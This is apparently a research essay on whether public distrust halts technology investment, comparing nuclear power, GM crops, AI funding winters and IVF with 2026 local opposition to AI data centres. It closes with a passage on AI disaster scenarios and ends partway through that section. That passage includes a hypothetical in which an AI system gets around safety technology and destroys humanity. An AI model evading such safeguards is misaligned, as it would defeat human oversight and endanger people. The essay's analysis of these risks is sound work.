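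The nuclear industry has stagnated worldwide. The number of operating reactors has fallen from a peak of 438 in 2002 to 404 at the start of 2026, and nuclear's share of electricity has fallen from 17.5% in 1996 to 9%, according to The Ecologist. Construction has moved to countries where the public has less power to object. IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) reports that construction started on ten reactors in 2025, nine in China and one in Russia. World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026) counts eleven, with a second in Russia, and finds that governments' targets would together triple nuclear capacity by 2050. Meeting those targets would eventually require building reactors about six times as fast as now. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) still considers public confidence essential for finding sites, forty years after Chernobyl.

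### Genetically modified crops

Scientists insert genes into genetically modified (GM) crops to give them useful traits, such as the ability to survive a weedkiller. American farmers began planting them on a large scale in 1996. In March of that year, the British government admitted that bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease," had probably spread to people, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. GM crops had nothing to do with BSE, but they reached European shops just as trust in food regulators was collapsing.

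British shoppers were willing to buy GM food at first. Two supermarket chains introduced a clearly labelled GM tomato paste in 1996, and it sold well, helped by a low price. Opinion turned against GM food after August 1998, when the scientist Árpád Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats in his laboratory. The Royal Society later judged the experiment flawed, but by then the large supermarkets had begun to remove GM ingredients from their own-brand products.

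The EU approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops between October 1998 and May 2004, though no law imposed this moratorium. Approval needed the support of a large majority of governments, and in June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing GM products. After those rules came into force, the European Commission, the EU's executive, ended the moratorium by allowing imports of a GM sweetcorn.

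GM crop research in Europe fell quickly. Field trials are a rough measure of research spending, since companies run them on crops they hope to sell. A 2003 study for the European Commission found that applications for field trials fell by 76% between 1998 and 2001, and that about three-fifths of the private companies surveyed had cancelled GM research projects. Some companies moved their work abroad. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant-science business to North Carolina and stopped developing GM crops solely for the European market.

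Meanwhile, farmers in the Americas were rapidly planting more GM crops. The worldwide area of GM crops rose from 27.8 million hectares in 1998 to 81 million in 2004, according to ISAAA, an organisation that promotes them, and more than 90% of it was in North and South America. GM varieties made up 54% of US soybeans in 2000 and 85% in 2004. The moratorium therefore stopped new approvals in Europe but did not stop the technology.

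But European distrust of GM crops affected what companies developed elsewhere. In May 2004 Monsanto, the largest GM seed company, shelved a weedkiller-resistant wheat, largely because American and Canadian farmers feared that buyers in Europe and Japan would refuse their exports. *The Contraction of Agbiotech Product Quality Innovation* (Graff, Zilberman and Bennett, 2009) found that research on GM crops with qualities such as healthier oils slowed sharply after 1998. Shoppers' distrust threatened crops that people eat directly more than it threatened animal feed. European shoppers who refused GM food kept buying meat and milk, which needed no GM label even if the animals had eaten imported GM soya.

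Ending the moratorium did little to increase planting. EU farmers still grow only one GM crop, mostly in Spain. It is an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved before the moratorium. In a 2010 Eurobarometer survey, 61% of Europeans disagreed that the development of GM food should be encouraged. Distrust that began with a few scares kept GM crops out of most of Europe's fields long after many American farmers were growing them routinely.

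### The AI winters

AI research has been through two long funding droughts, and in both it was mainly the funders who lost confidence. In 1972 the Science Research Council, which paid for much of the science in British universities, asked James Lighthill to review AI. Lighthill was an eminent applied mathematician who did not work in the field.

His report, published in 1973, divided AI into three parts. He saw some value in automating specific industrial tasks and in using computers to study the brain, but he was scathing about the attempt to connect the two by building general-purpose robots. One of his main objections was the "combinatorial explosion." If a program has ten choices at each step, it must consider a million sequences to look six steps ahead and a trillion to look twelve ahead, so methods that worked on toy problems failed on realistic ones.

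The council then cut its support, and AI research in Britain shrank to a few universities. The public had almost no part in this. The BBC broadcast a debate between Lighthill and three AI researchers, but there was no movement against AI and no vote on it. A small group of officials could do so much damage because the research had few other funders.

Politics played a larger part in the American cuts. In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress barred the Defense Department from funding research unless it was directly related to a military purpose. Opposition to the war contributed to this, so public distrust played an indirect part, but the distrust was of the military rather than AI. The department's research agency, now called DARPA, then asked AI laboratories for practical results and was often disappointed. In 1976 it ended a five-year speech recognition programme without funding the follow-up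 that researchers wanted.

The second AI winter began in the late 1980s, after companies found that "expert systems," programs built from specialists' rules, were expensive to maintain, and the market for specialised AI computers collapsed. In the early 1990s DARPA ended its ten-year Strategic Computing Initiative, an attempt to build thinking machines, and moved money to more practical computing. *Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists this as an example of technological restraint. But DARPA ended the program because of poor results, not because it thought the machines were too dangerous to build.

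IBM reportedly wound down its AI research around 1960, partly because its salesmen found that "electronic brains" made customers uneasy about their jobs. Other laboratories continued their research, so AI development did not stop.

Defeaters, in Chalmers's sense, mostly did not cause the AI winters. Researchers had run into real limits in their methods and computers, and the officials who stopped funding them were partly right about those limits. Officials were also easily persuaded to resume funding. Japan announced a large AI programme, the Fifth Generation project, in 1982, and Britain responded the next year with the £350 million Alvey programme, which had AI as one of its main subjects. Competition from Japan thus helped end Britain's first AI winter, which had lasted about ten years.

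### In vitro fertilisation

In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, survived early distrust from the public and official funders. In a 1969 Harris poll, most Americans thought that "test-tube babies" went against God's will. Two years later, Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe's IVF research, citing safety doubts among other reasons. The two men continued with private money, much of it from an American heiress.

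Some opponents stopped particular attempts. In 1973 a department head at Columbia University in New York discovered that a colleague was trying IVF for a Florida couple, and destroyed the experiment. The couple sued and won $50,000. But the department head had no power over what doctors did elsewhere.

Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born in England in July 1978. The following month Gallup found that 60% of Americans approved of the procedure. Her good health had evidently eased one of the main fears, that IVF would produce babies with terrible defects. A failed pregnancy or a badly disabled child might have had the opposite effect, so the public's approval was partly a matter of luck.

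The American government still refused to fund IVF research. From 1975, federal funding needed the approval of an ethics board, and in 1980 the government let the board lapse without replacing it, which left the research without federal support until 1993. Private clinics relied on patients' fees instead, and the first American IVF baby was born in December 1981. IVF and related treatments have since produced more than 12 million children. When Costa Rica's supreme court banned IVF in 2000, couples who could afford it went abroad, and the country allowed it again in the mid-2010s.

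### When does distrust stop investment?

Public distrust seems more likely to stop a technology when people have a substitute, opponents can easily block projects, investors must risk a lot of money before they earn anything, and the country would lose little to foreign competitors by stopping. Nuclear power in the United States met all four conditions, while IVF met almost none.

| Case | Substitute | Where opponents could block it | Money at risk | Cost of falling behind other countries | Result |
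|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors, United States | Coal and gas | Licences, courts, local evacuation plans | Billions of dollars per plant | Low | No orders for about 30 years |
| GM crops, EU | Conventional crops and imports | EU approval, supermarkets | Over $100 million per new trait | Low for consumers, higher for seed companies | Very little planting |
| AI research, Britain in the 1970s | Other research | One main funder | Small | Low until the 1980s | About ten years of little funding |
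| IVF | None for many couples | Individual hospitals and funders | Small | Low, but patients could travel | Worldwide use |

Distrust of a technology is easier to act on when there is a good substitute. Qian (2023), in *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, found that nuclear growth slowed more after Chernobyl in democracies with large fossil-fuel reserves. This may be because their citizens had an easy alternative or because their fossil-fuel companies had more political influence, and both probably mattered. France, which had little oil or gas, decided in 1974 to get most of its electricity from reactors and continued to open new ones after Chernobyl. Similarly, many couples had no alternative to IVF if they wanted a child genetically their own.

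Opponents also need a way to block the technology. Shoreham, a nuclear plant on Long Island, New York, cost more than $5 billion. Federal rules introduced after the Three Mile Island accident required an evacuation plan, but in 1983 the county decided that no plan could work and refused to take part in one. The plant received its full-power licence in April 1989, but it shut two months later and never restarted. The county could obstruct a finished plant because the approval process gave it an essential role.

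Korzekwa adds that regulators often side with opponents partly because they take the blame if they approve something that goes badly, but get little credit if it goes well and almost no blame for refusing something beneficial. This bias makes every required approval more useful to a technology's opponents. It would have mattered less for early IVF, because most private clinics did not need a regulator's approval for each treatment.

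High upfront costs make delays and political uncertainty more damaging. In 2017, two South Carolina utilities abandoned a pair of half-built reactors after long delays and large overruns. Two similar reactors in Georgia survived with federal support, but their expected cost had already risen from $14 billion to $23 billion, according to Makarin and colleagues. By their figures, recent Chinese reactors cost about $2 billion each and took four to six years to build. Investors who could lose billions to a new rule or a lawsuit have a reason to stay away even if the public never wins a ban.

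Foreign competition matters most when falling behind would be dangerous. A country that stopped building reactors could burn coal, import electricity, or buy a foreign reactor later. Italy, for example, has bought a good deal of its power from France, much of it nuclear. Militaries were much less willing to give up nuclear technology. The US Navy kept ordering nuclear submarines throughout the decades when American utilities ordered no reactors, and none of the five original nuclear powers gave up its nuclear weapons, despite public fear of them.

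These conditions come from a handful of cases, and several usually appear together, so nobody can say how much each one contributes. Distrust can probably stop a technology without all four. In Europe, a single approval system and readily available substitutes were enough to keep farmers from planting GM crops that their American competitors were growing profitably.

### Is technological restraint more common than people suppose?

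Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* that people underestimate how often societies hold back from a promising technology. His examples include nuclear-powered aircraft, weather-control weapons, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states have considered or started. His wider survey contains about 160 candidate cases, although he says many need much more analysis.

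He also explains why people might miss such cases. Few people have heard of weapons that nobody built, while the atomic bomb is famous. When people do learn of an abandoned technology, they may assume it could never have worked, because otherwise its developers would have raced to build it. Both effects make technological progress look more inevitable than it was.

The list is weaker evidence about public distrust in particular. Maas says that only a few cases seem to reflect concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure. Others resulted from cost, bureaucratic rivalry or political instability. Some may have had technical causes. For instance, Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to the masculine image of petrol cars, but their batteries also gave them a much shorter range.

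In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) makes a similar argument, citing technologies that people have slowed because of safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, GM food, human cloning and much medical research. She notes that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A for about three decades, though the bacteria kill about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She concludes that economic pressure is weaker than people tend to think. Penicillin was discovered in 1928, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though it had no strong opponents.

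Grace also argues that countries can hold back without a treaty. Very few scientists have tried to alter the genes of future children, although a country that did so might gain an advantage. Stigma, professional rules and national laws have been enough to deter most of them, and China imprisoned the scientist who did it. This helps answer the claim that only a world government could stop AI. But much of her list shows slower progress rather than a halt. France and several other places banned fracking, another of her examples, while American companies used it to produce record amounts of oil and gas.

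The main objection to both arguments is that AI is more profitable than the technologies people gave up. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, a forum essay, notes that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps recover its costs a few years later. A reactor takes much longer, so nuclear companies had less to offer politicians deciding whether to support them. The start-up Mechanize, which wants to automate the whole economy, goes further and claims that AI's future is already decided. Drago (2025), in *Technocalvinism*, rejects this as determinism and argues that people can still choose which kinds of AI to build first.

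Rough estimates support the objection about profit. AI Impacts, the research group for which both Grace and Korzekwa wrote, estimates that some countries gave up $1 billion to $10 billion a year, plus 1,000 to 10,000 lives, by resisting nuclear power. Korzekwa's own estimate is tens of billions of dollars a year in some countries. Investors now put hundreds of billions of dollars a year into AI, which suggests that they expect far larger gains. Opposition has blocked most experiments in geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, even though AI Impacts estimates that it might be worth trillions of dollars a year. But its benefits would be spread across the world, so no company could collect more than a small part of them. Korzekwa considers this uncertainty about who would profit the biggest reason to doubt that his cases show strong restraint, and he expects AI companies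 to capture more of the value they create.

The military objection is also serious. States have given up some weapons, but usually when the weapons seemed unreliable, redundant or less useful than others they had. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly built an enormous programme to make them. AI can help with intelligence, cyberattacks and weapons design, and it can earn money in civilian markets, so a government has two reasons to continue. Maas accepts much of this. He notes that restraint was easier for technologies with a long and uncertain path to any payoff, no profitable uses along the way, and a single institution in charge. He thinks AI fits that description poorly.

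Grace replies that a technology is not valuable to its makers if it would probably destroy them. If governments and companies came to believe that about advanced AI, profit and military rivalry would no longer be reasons to build it. But either all of them would have to believe it, or those who did would have to be able to stop the others. None of the cases here required such broad agreement, because other countries' reactors and GM crops did not threaten the countries that had rejected them the way a rival's AI might.

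AI still resembles nuclear power in its high upfront costs and its need for local permission, both of which favour its opponents. But a company can move a planned data centre to another state or country more easily than a utility can move a power station away from its customers. Opponents would also find AI research harder to recognise than a reactor, as Korzekwa points out, because a data centre training a new model may look the same from outside as one updating a search engine.

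## Is public distrust reducing investment in AI now?

Public distrust has helped stop or delay many American data centres, but nobody has shown that it has reduced total investment in AI. Opponents use hearings, zoning votes and lawsuits, much as opponents of nuclear power did, but demand for AI is still growing.

### Do people distrust AI, its makers or its regulators?

Researchers at the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. They found that 46% were willing to trust AI systems, that is, to rely on a system's output or share information with it. The figure was 57% in emerging economies and 39% in advanced ones. In 17 countries also surveyed in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, the share of people worried about AI rose from 49% to 62%.

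In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. Half were more concerned, up from 37% in 2021, and 10% were more excited. Across the 25 countries where Pew asked this question, the share who were more concerned was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50%, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%.

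When Quinnipiac University polled about 1,400 American adults in March 2026, 76% said they could trust information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever. But someone can think that chatbots make a lot of mistakes without wanting to stop anybody from building better ones.

Trust in companies is low too, though it may be recovering. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and Bentley University, 31% of Americans had at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, up from 21% in 2023. The question covered all businesses that use AI, not just AI laboratories. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 400 American voters and 120 AI researchers on who should manage the risks of advanced AI. About 26% of voters and 15% of researchers chose technology companies, while more than half of each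 group preferred treaties, intergovernmental organisations and NGOs. Voters were warier of national governments than researchers were, and more of them wanted to slow or pause AI development.

Across the 25 countries Pew surveyed, a median of 55% of people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. In India 89% did, while Americans were almost evenly split. Some people who distrust regulators may try to block AI locally because they think the national government won't control it. Others may oppose regulation because they don't want that government to have more power over anything.

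Distrust has not stopped people from using AI. About two-thirds of the people in the Melbourne study used it regularly. OpenAI reported 400 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2025 and 800 million that October. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who had never used an AI tool fell from 33% to 27% in about a year. Many of these users pay nothing, so more use does not always mean more revenue, but a company deciding whether to build a data centre will care more about use than about opinion polls.

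### Do customers, staff and investors make companies give up AI?

Some customers avoid AI products. In experiments that Mesut Cicek and colleagues published in 2024, people were less willing to buy a product if its description mentioned artificial intelligence, especially if the product was a risky purchase. In 2025, the chief executive of the language-learning company Duolingo announced that it would be "AI-first." Users protested online, and he later blamed the backlash for user growth at the low end of the company's forecast. Daily users had still grown by about 40% in a year.

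Public criticism has also ended some AI products. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, searched 2,109 entries in a public database of AI controversies and found 91 cases in which an organisation had abandoned an AI system. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of them, and feedback from users, campaigners, journalists and others contributed to about half. But 85% of the systems were already in use, so the organisations had paid to build them.

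A database of controversies will contain a lot of public anger, so Chappidi and Singh also surveyed 28 people who work on AI systems. The respondents described 12 abandoned projects and five more that they thought their organisations should have abandoned. Technical difficulties were a factor in 14 of the 17 projects, lack of resources in nine, organisational problems in nine, and ethical concerns in only three. The sample is small, but a larger 2025 survey by S&P Global Market Intelligence also found mostly practical obstacles. In that survey, 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI projects, up from 17% a year earlier, mainly because of cost, data privacy and security.

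An abandoned project doesn't always mean less spending on AI. Several practitioners told Chappidi and Singh that their organisations had found it cheaper or easier to pay someone else for a system. Other projects came back in a new form or place. HireVue removed facial analysis from its software for screening job applicants but kept selling the software, and Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued in Pittsburgh.

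AI companies compete hard for skilled staff, which gives employees some power over them. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and Google let the contract expire. The Pentagon gave the work to other contractors.

Investors have become more cautious, mainly because they doubt that AI will be profitable enough. CNews' *ИИ-бум на $10 трлн «дал трещину». Отменено строительство 47 ЦОДов* (2026) reports that CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, lost nearly a quarter of its market value between October 5 and 11, 2026, and that OpenAI was among several companies that postponed selling shares to the public. The article attributes this to rising interest rates and doubts about whether AI revenue will cover the cost of the data centres. Gerke's *Amerikas KI-Goldrausch verliert an Schwung* cites an estimate by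 the research firm Gartner that companies like CoreWeave need $8.5 trillion of revenue by 2030 to justify their plans, while AI developers will earn at most $3.6 trillion. These would be reasons to expect a market correction even if everyone trusted AI. Shareholders who objected to AI itself would struggle to change policy at Meta or Alphabet, whose founders control most of the votes.

### How many data centres have opponents stopped?

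Local opposition to data centres is the clearest way public opinion now affects AI spending. At least three organisations publish running totals, but they count different things.

Data Center Watch, maintained by an analyst at the company 10a Labs, counts projects that opponents have blocked or delayed. Its *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* includes only projects with a published value. Heatmap Pro, the data service of a climate news site, counts cancellations that followed sustained local opposition. Its staff find them by surveying officials and searching regulatory filings and local news. Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, counts projects that community opposition has stopped.

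| Tracker | What it counts | Period | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 2025 | 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | January–March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | Cancelled | January–September 2026 | Not given | $260 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | Cancelled | July–September 2026 | Not given | $130 billion |
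| Relae | Stopped | July–September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion |

The first-quarter total comes from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* and the second-quarter total from Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). The Heatmap Pro figures come from Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026).

All three trackers show far more trouble than in earlier years. Heatmap Pro recorded two cancellations in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, 21 of them in the second half of the year (Gizmodo, 2026). Relae counted 16 in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier, according to *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026).

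For that quarter, Heatmap Pro's dollar total is twice Relae's. One tracker may have found projects the other missed. They may also disagree about what stopped a project. Relae's 16 projects were worth an average of $4 billion each, so disagreement about a few large ones could explain much of the gap.

*Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives Relae's breakdown of the 16 projects. Local governments formally rejected seven and ended another four through zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five. The 11 government decisions are fairly clear evidence that opposition mattered, but a developer who withdraws after a protest may also have been short of money or electricity.

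### How large are the losses beside total spending?

Heatmap counts $260 billion of cancelled spending, which developers would have spread over several years. If they had spread it over four, the loss would be $65 billion a year, or about 8% of the $800 billion or more that the largest technology companies are expected to spend on data centres and AI in 2026. Heatmap compares the full $260 billion with that single year's spending, which misleadingly makes the loss look like a third of the total.

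Many of these projects would probably have failed anyway. Analysts at the investment firm Bernstein think only about 35% of planned American data centres are realistic, according to CNews. If the same was true of the cancelled ones, opponents stopped about $91 billion of realistic projects, or $23 billion a year, less than 3% of this year's spending.

On the other hand, only about 60% of projects disclose their size. If the others were similar in size, the full total would be about $430 billion, or $108 billion a year (about 14% of this year's spending), before any allowance for unrealistic plans. The losses would also accumulate if opponents stopped another $91 billion of real projects every year. By the fourth year, annual spending would be $91 billion lower than otherwise, unless developers built those projects elsewhere.

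Opponents of data centres may well keep getting projects cancelled. Heatmap estimates that about $1 trillion of data-centre investment faces sustained or meaningful opposition and that about half of the projects that met a local backlash in 2026 were cancelled. But the number of active opposition groups is now growing more slowly. Data Center Watch counted 396 at the end of 2025 and 833 three months later, according to Fortune (2026), and 843 in its second-quarter report.

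### Is opposition to data centres distrust of AI?

People oppose data centres for several reasons, only some of which involve AI. In *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance*, Denning (2026) lists rising power bills, land and water use, and AI's threat to jobs, and reports that more than 70% of Americans oppose data-centre construction in their area. Someone who worries about power bills might object just as strongly to another large user of electricity, such as an aluminium smelter.

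A survey in Fortune (2026) found that 8% of Americans who oppose data centres live near one. This is weak evidence that most opponents dislike AI in general rather than the noise or traffic. Few Americans live near a data centre, so the figure could be about as low among supporters. And opponents who don't live near one may still fear that a data centre will come to their town or raise prices across their region.

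Some opponents of data centres mainly distrust the developers. Relae considers a lack of transparency one of the main issues for communities. One AI data centre used 29 million gallons of water over 15 months before neighbours noticed low water pressure, according to Tom's Hardware. This counts as public distrust because residents who have seen such cases doubt developers' promises, even if they don't object to chatbots.

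People also turn against data centres after years of living with them. Loudoun County, Virginia, has about 233 data-centre buildings, which provide roughly 39% of its budget. Amazon bought a former university campus there for $427 million in 2026 and planned four more buildings. In October, after widespread opposition from residents, it agreed never to build data centres on the site, as Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026) reports. Most of the land will go to housing and other uses, and Amazon will give the county 25 acres and $5 million. The residents know what data centres are like and how much tax they bring in, so their opposition is hard to dismiss as fear of the unfamiliar.

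### Local moratoria and the Texas pause

Many towns and counties have adopted moratoria (temporary legal pauses), usually on new data center applications. The research firm SemiAnalysis had tracked more than 400 local restrictions in 17 states by September 2026 and compared the active ones with records of thousands of projects. Only three projects were likely to be late, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026). Their combined capacity was 2.3 gigawatts, about 6% of the 38 gigawatts SemiAnalysis expects to open in the United States in 2027.

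Moratoria rarely cancel existing approvals, and many expire before a developer needs the next one. Some don't cover the project's site. For example, a SpaceX project in Brownsville, Texas, is on land that the city removed from its limits, so the city's moratorium doesn't apply to it. However, a Pennsylvania township delayed a project by the developer NorthPoint because it acted before the company applied for approval.

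SemiAnalysis's finding is reassuring for AI companies in the short run, but it is weak evidence about later years. Builders have already started work on 22 of the 38 gigawatts, and most of the rest has financing, so even a very effective campaign in 2026 would have had little effect on 2027. The 6% figure also excludes projects that councils rejected individually.

State rules could do more damage than local ones, because a developer cannot escape them by moving to the next county. In the first quarter of 2026, legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoria, and Data Center Watch reports that Maine came within one House vote of passing the first. New York, Texas, Pennsylvania and Oregon acted that summer. New York's pause accounts for 0.8 of the 2.3 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis counts as delayed. That total excludes Texas, which could matter more.

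In August 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental regulator not to issue permits for data-centre projects. The law firm Bracewell expects the pause to last until mid-December, when ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas power grid, should finish a review. Abbott imposed the pause without the legislature and can lift it himself.

The pause applies whether or not a project is waiting for a grid connection. Many developers have tried to avoid that wait by burning gas on site, but in Texas large generators generally need an air-quality permit from the same regulator, so a developer can lose access to both grid power and on-site gas. An analyst at SemiAnalysis said the firm would worry about a strict state moratorium that covered even off-grid projects, and he named Texas when describing one.

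For most projects, however, four and a half months is a short delay. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) gives typical construction times of 12 to 18 months. A project that needed its permit in September would open a few months late, while one that had to wait until 2028 for electricity might lose no time. A longer pause would be more serious, and the Texas legislature could write permanent rules when it next meets in January 2027.

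The Texas pause seems to be mostly about electricity. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) lists Texas among the governments that have acted early to give themselves time to write rules, and it links Texas with electricity. By late 2025, large users had asked ERCOT for more than 200 gigawatts of connections, over twice the highest demand the grid had ever met. Many of those requests were speculative, and a review that removed them could help serious developers. Abbott was also seeking re-election in November, so he had a reason to respond to unhappy voters. But I would not attribute the whole pause to distrust, because a governor who fully trusted AI companies would still have to worry about blackouts.

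### What the midterm elections changed

Data centres were a major issue in the November 2026 midterm elections, and opposition to them crossed party lines. In Pennsylvania, opponents had halted or delayed more than a quarter of the state's 90-plus planned projects. Both candidates in one competitive congressional district there tried to appear tough on developers. UA.News' *Over a quarter of Pennsylvania data center projects halted or delayed* reports that the Democrat wanted to deny developers special tax incentives, while the Republican had introduced a bill to protect towns from developers' lawsuits.

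McLaren says ballot measures on data centres dominated the election. Their effect on votes for candidates is less clear. Party control flipped in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, but local data centres had mixed effects in rural counties, according to a Daily Yonder analysis summarised alongside McLaren's report.

Later that month several leading House Democrats called for a national moratorium on new data centres. Such a law would prevent developers from moving to a more permissive state. But President Trump could veto it, and in October he urged developers to pay nearby communities a "dividend" and get their projects built. A national moratorium therefore looks unlikely before 2029, unless two-thirds of each chamber supports it.

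### Are blocked projects lost or moved?

Some developers have continued with data centres after losing a local vote. In August 2025 Tucson's city council refused to annex land for Project Blue, a large data centre that would have used the city's water. The developer changed the cooling system to use less water and continued the project outside the city limits. In Saline, Michigan, construction of a data centre began weeks after residents voted against it, according to Fortune (2026).

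National restrictions can also push data centres elsewhere. Singapore stopped approving new ones from 2019 to 2022, mainly because of the land and electricity they use, and developers built many across the border in Johor, Malaysia. Archie Hall, a journalist at *The Economist* who visited Michigan and Ohio, guesses that American moratoria will affect where companies build more than whether they build.

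Nobody knows what share of the blocked projects has moved. The published totals count cancellations but not replacements, which may have a different name, owner or size. A developer that does move has to buy land and apply for power again, and the new site may be farther from customers. Some developers now offer residents money for their support. A company in Pennsylvania offered households $10,000 each, which some residents considered too little.

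### What would show an effect on total investment?

So far, distrust has reduced the number of approved sites and delayed some projects, but forecasts of total spending have gone up. In May 2026, after a record quarter for blocked projects, the credit-rating agency Moody's raised its forecast of 2026 capital spending by six large American cloud companies to $785 billion and forecast nearly $1 trillion for 2027 (Fortune, 2026). In October, Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* reported that construction starts were still rising. Spending might have risen faster without the opposition, but these figures rule out a large fall.

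Chips and electricity are probably still scarcer than sites. If a company has enough chips for 10 data centres and permission to build 12, losing two sites does not reduce its total spending. Losing four would leave it with chips that it cannot install. An early sign that sites were becoming scarcer than chips would be a sharp rise in the price of land that already has approval and a power connection. Amazon paid about four times the assessed value for its site in Loudoun, where the zoning had made a data centre seem likely, but one sale does not show that prices are rising generally.

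Lenders may react to public distrust before total spending falls. American banks now look more closely at local support and permits before lending to a new data centre, according to Dagens PS' *Motståndet mot datacenter växer*. If banks charged more only for projects in hostile counties, distrust would just have moved money towards friendlier ones. Distrust would probably have raised the cost of the whole build-out if banks charged more for data centres everywhere and cited local opposition as the reason.

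Late data centre openings are weaker evidence, because opposition is only one possible cause. The research firm Sightline Climate warned in February 2026 that up to half of the data centres due to open that year could be late. Axios lists power constraints and grid equipment shortages among the causes, as well as opposition. SemiAnalysis disputes that half are late but agrees that there are delays and cancellations.

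A better test would compare towns where a data centre narrowly won approval with towns where one narrowly lost. Researchers could follow each developer for several years, including its projects abroad, to see how much of the lost capacity it replaced. If developers replaced nearly all of it, distrust would have changed where AI investment went but barely reduced the total. The projects that opponents blocked in 2026 might otherwise have opened in 2028 or 2029, so results would not be available before then.

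## Could a disaster caused by AI lead to a halt?

A disaster caused by AI could lead to a halt, but probably only if it killed a large number of people and rival governments blamed AI development itself rather than a fault that engineers could fix. The incidents of 2026 were much milder and led to several inquiries, a voluntary agreement and company pauses that lasted weeks. But a disaster could change the minds of whole governments at once, whereas opponents of data centres win one site at a time.

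### From a disaster to a ban

The argument that a disaster would cause a halt has four steps:

1. An AI system does serious harm that the public can see.
2. The public and officials blame AI development itself.
3. Governments restrict development.
4. The restriction holds in every country that could continue the work.

People who study AI risk call such a disaster a warning shot, provided that it leaves society able to respond.

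In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might avoid destruction by AI. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. Humanity might ban research that would make AI that powerful, which they call a "cultural plateau." Extremely powerful systems might have no reason to destroy humanity. Or people might reliably detect and disable any that had a reason to. Only the ban is a halt caused by people's choices.

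Cappelen and colleagues see three obstacles to a ban. There is no worldwide agreement that AI threatens humanity's survival. Companies and governments have strong reasons to keep developing AI, because it is useful and profitable. And developers are racing each other, so none wants to stop alone.

An accident could help overcome two of these obstacles by convincing people that AI is dangerous and by giving governments something obvious to agree on, such as a ban on the capability that caused the accident. It would not make AI less profitable. Cappelen and colleagues call accidents one of the most plausible routes to a ban. They also consider two others, a long public debate like the one that ended slavery and persuasion by AI systems themselves.

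Their precedents are not very strong. They say the *Hindenburg* disaster of 1937 ended the development of airships, but aeroplanes were already overtaking them, and Pan American began carrying passengers across the Atlantic by aeroplane two years later. They also cite Three Mile Island, although American reactor orders had collapsed before that accident. They acknowledge that air pollution kills about seven million people a year and cars more than a million, yet neither has been banned. Airships and reactors, unlike cars, also had good substitutes.

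They also doubt that a ban would last, since no accident has held back a technology for a thousand years. This matters for their question of how humanity could survive for millennia, but it matters less here, because a ten-year ban would be enough to halt AI development.

### Which accidents would people blame on AI development?

Cappelen and colleagues think that an accident is more likely to cause a ban if it is large, if an AI system clearly caused it, and if nobody could easily have avoided it by adjusting the system. Small accidents are likely but would persuade few people to support a ban, while one that killed half of humanity would surely persuade the survivors but is much less likely. At that size, the collapse of trade and industry might stop AI development before anyone could vote on a ban.

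The history of the Boeing 737 MAX shows how much it matters whether people think a fault can be fixed. After one of these planes crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, regulators let the others keep flying. A second crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019 in similar circumstances, killing 157. China grounded the model the next day and the United States two days after that, and most other countries did the same without a treaty. Regulators blamed the model's design rather than aviation as a whole, and the American regulator allowed the planes to fly again after 20 months, once Boeing had changed the software.

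People might also react strongly to an incident that did little damage. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that people respond to what they believe about a technology, just as frightened depositors can ruin a sound bank. He thinks the mere expectation of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that a narrowly avoided accident, or even a faked one, might be enough to bring about a ban.

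### Would preventing small accidents make a ban less likely?

If accidents can cause a ban, preventing them might have a hidden downside. Cappelen and colleagues give an imaginary example. In 2030 an AI system could destroy a small city, but a safety technology stops it. Because the city survives, nobody intervenes, and companies keep building more powerful systems. In 2040 one of these gets around the old safety technology and destroys humanity.

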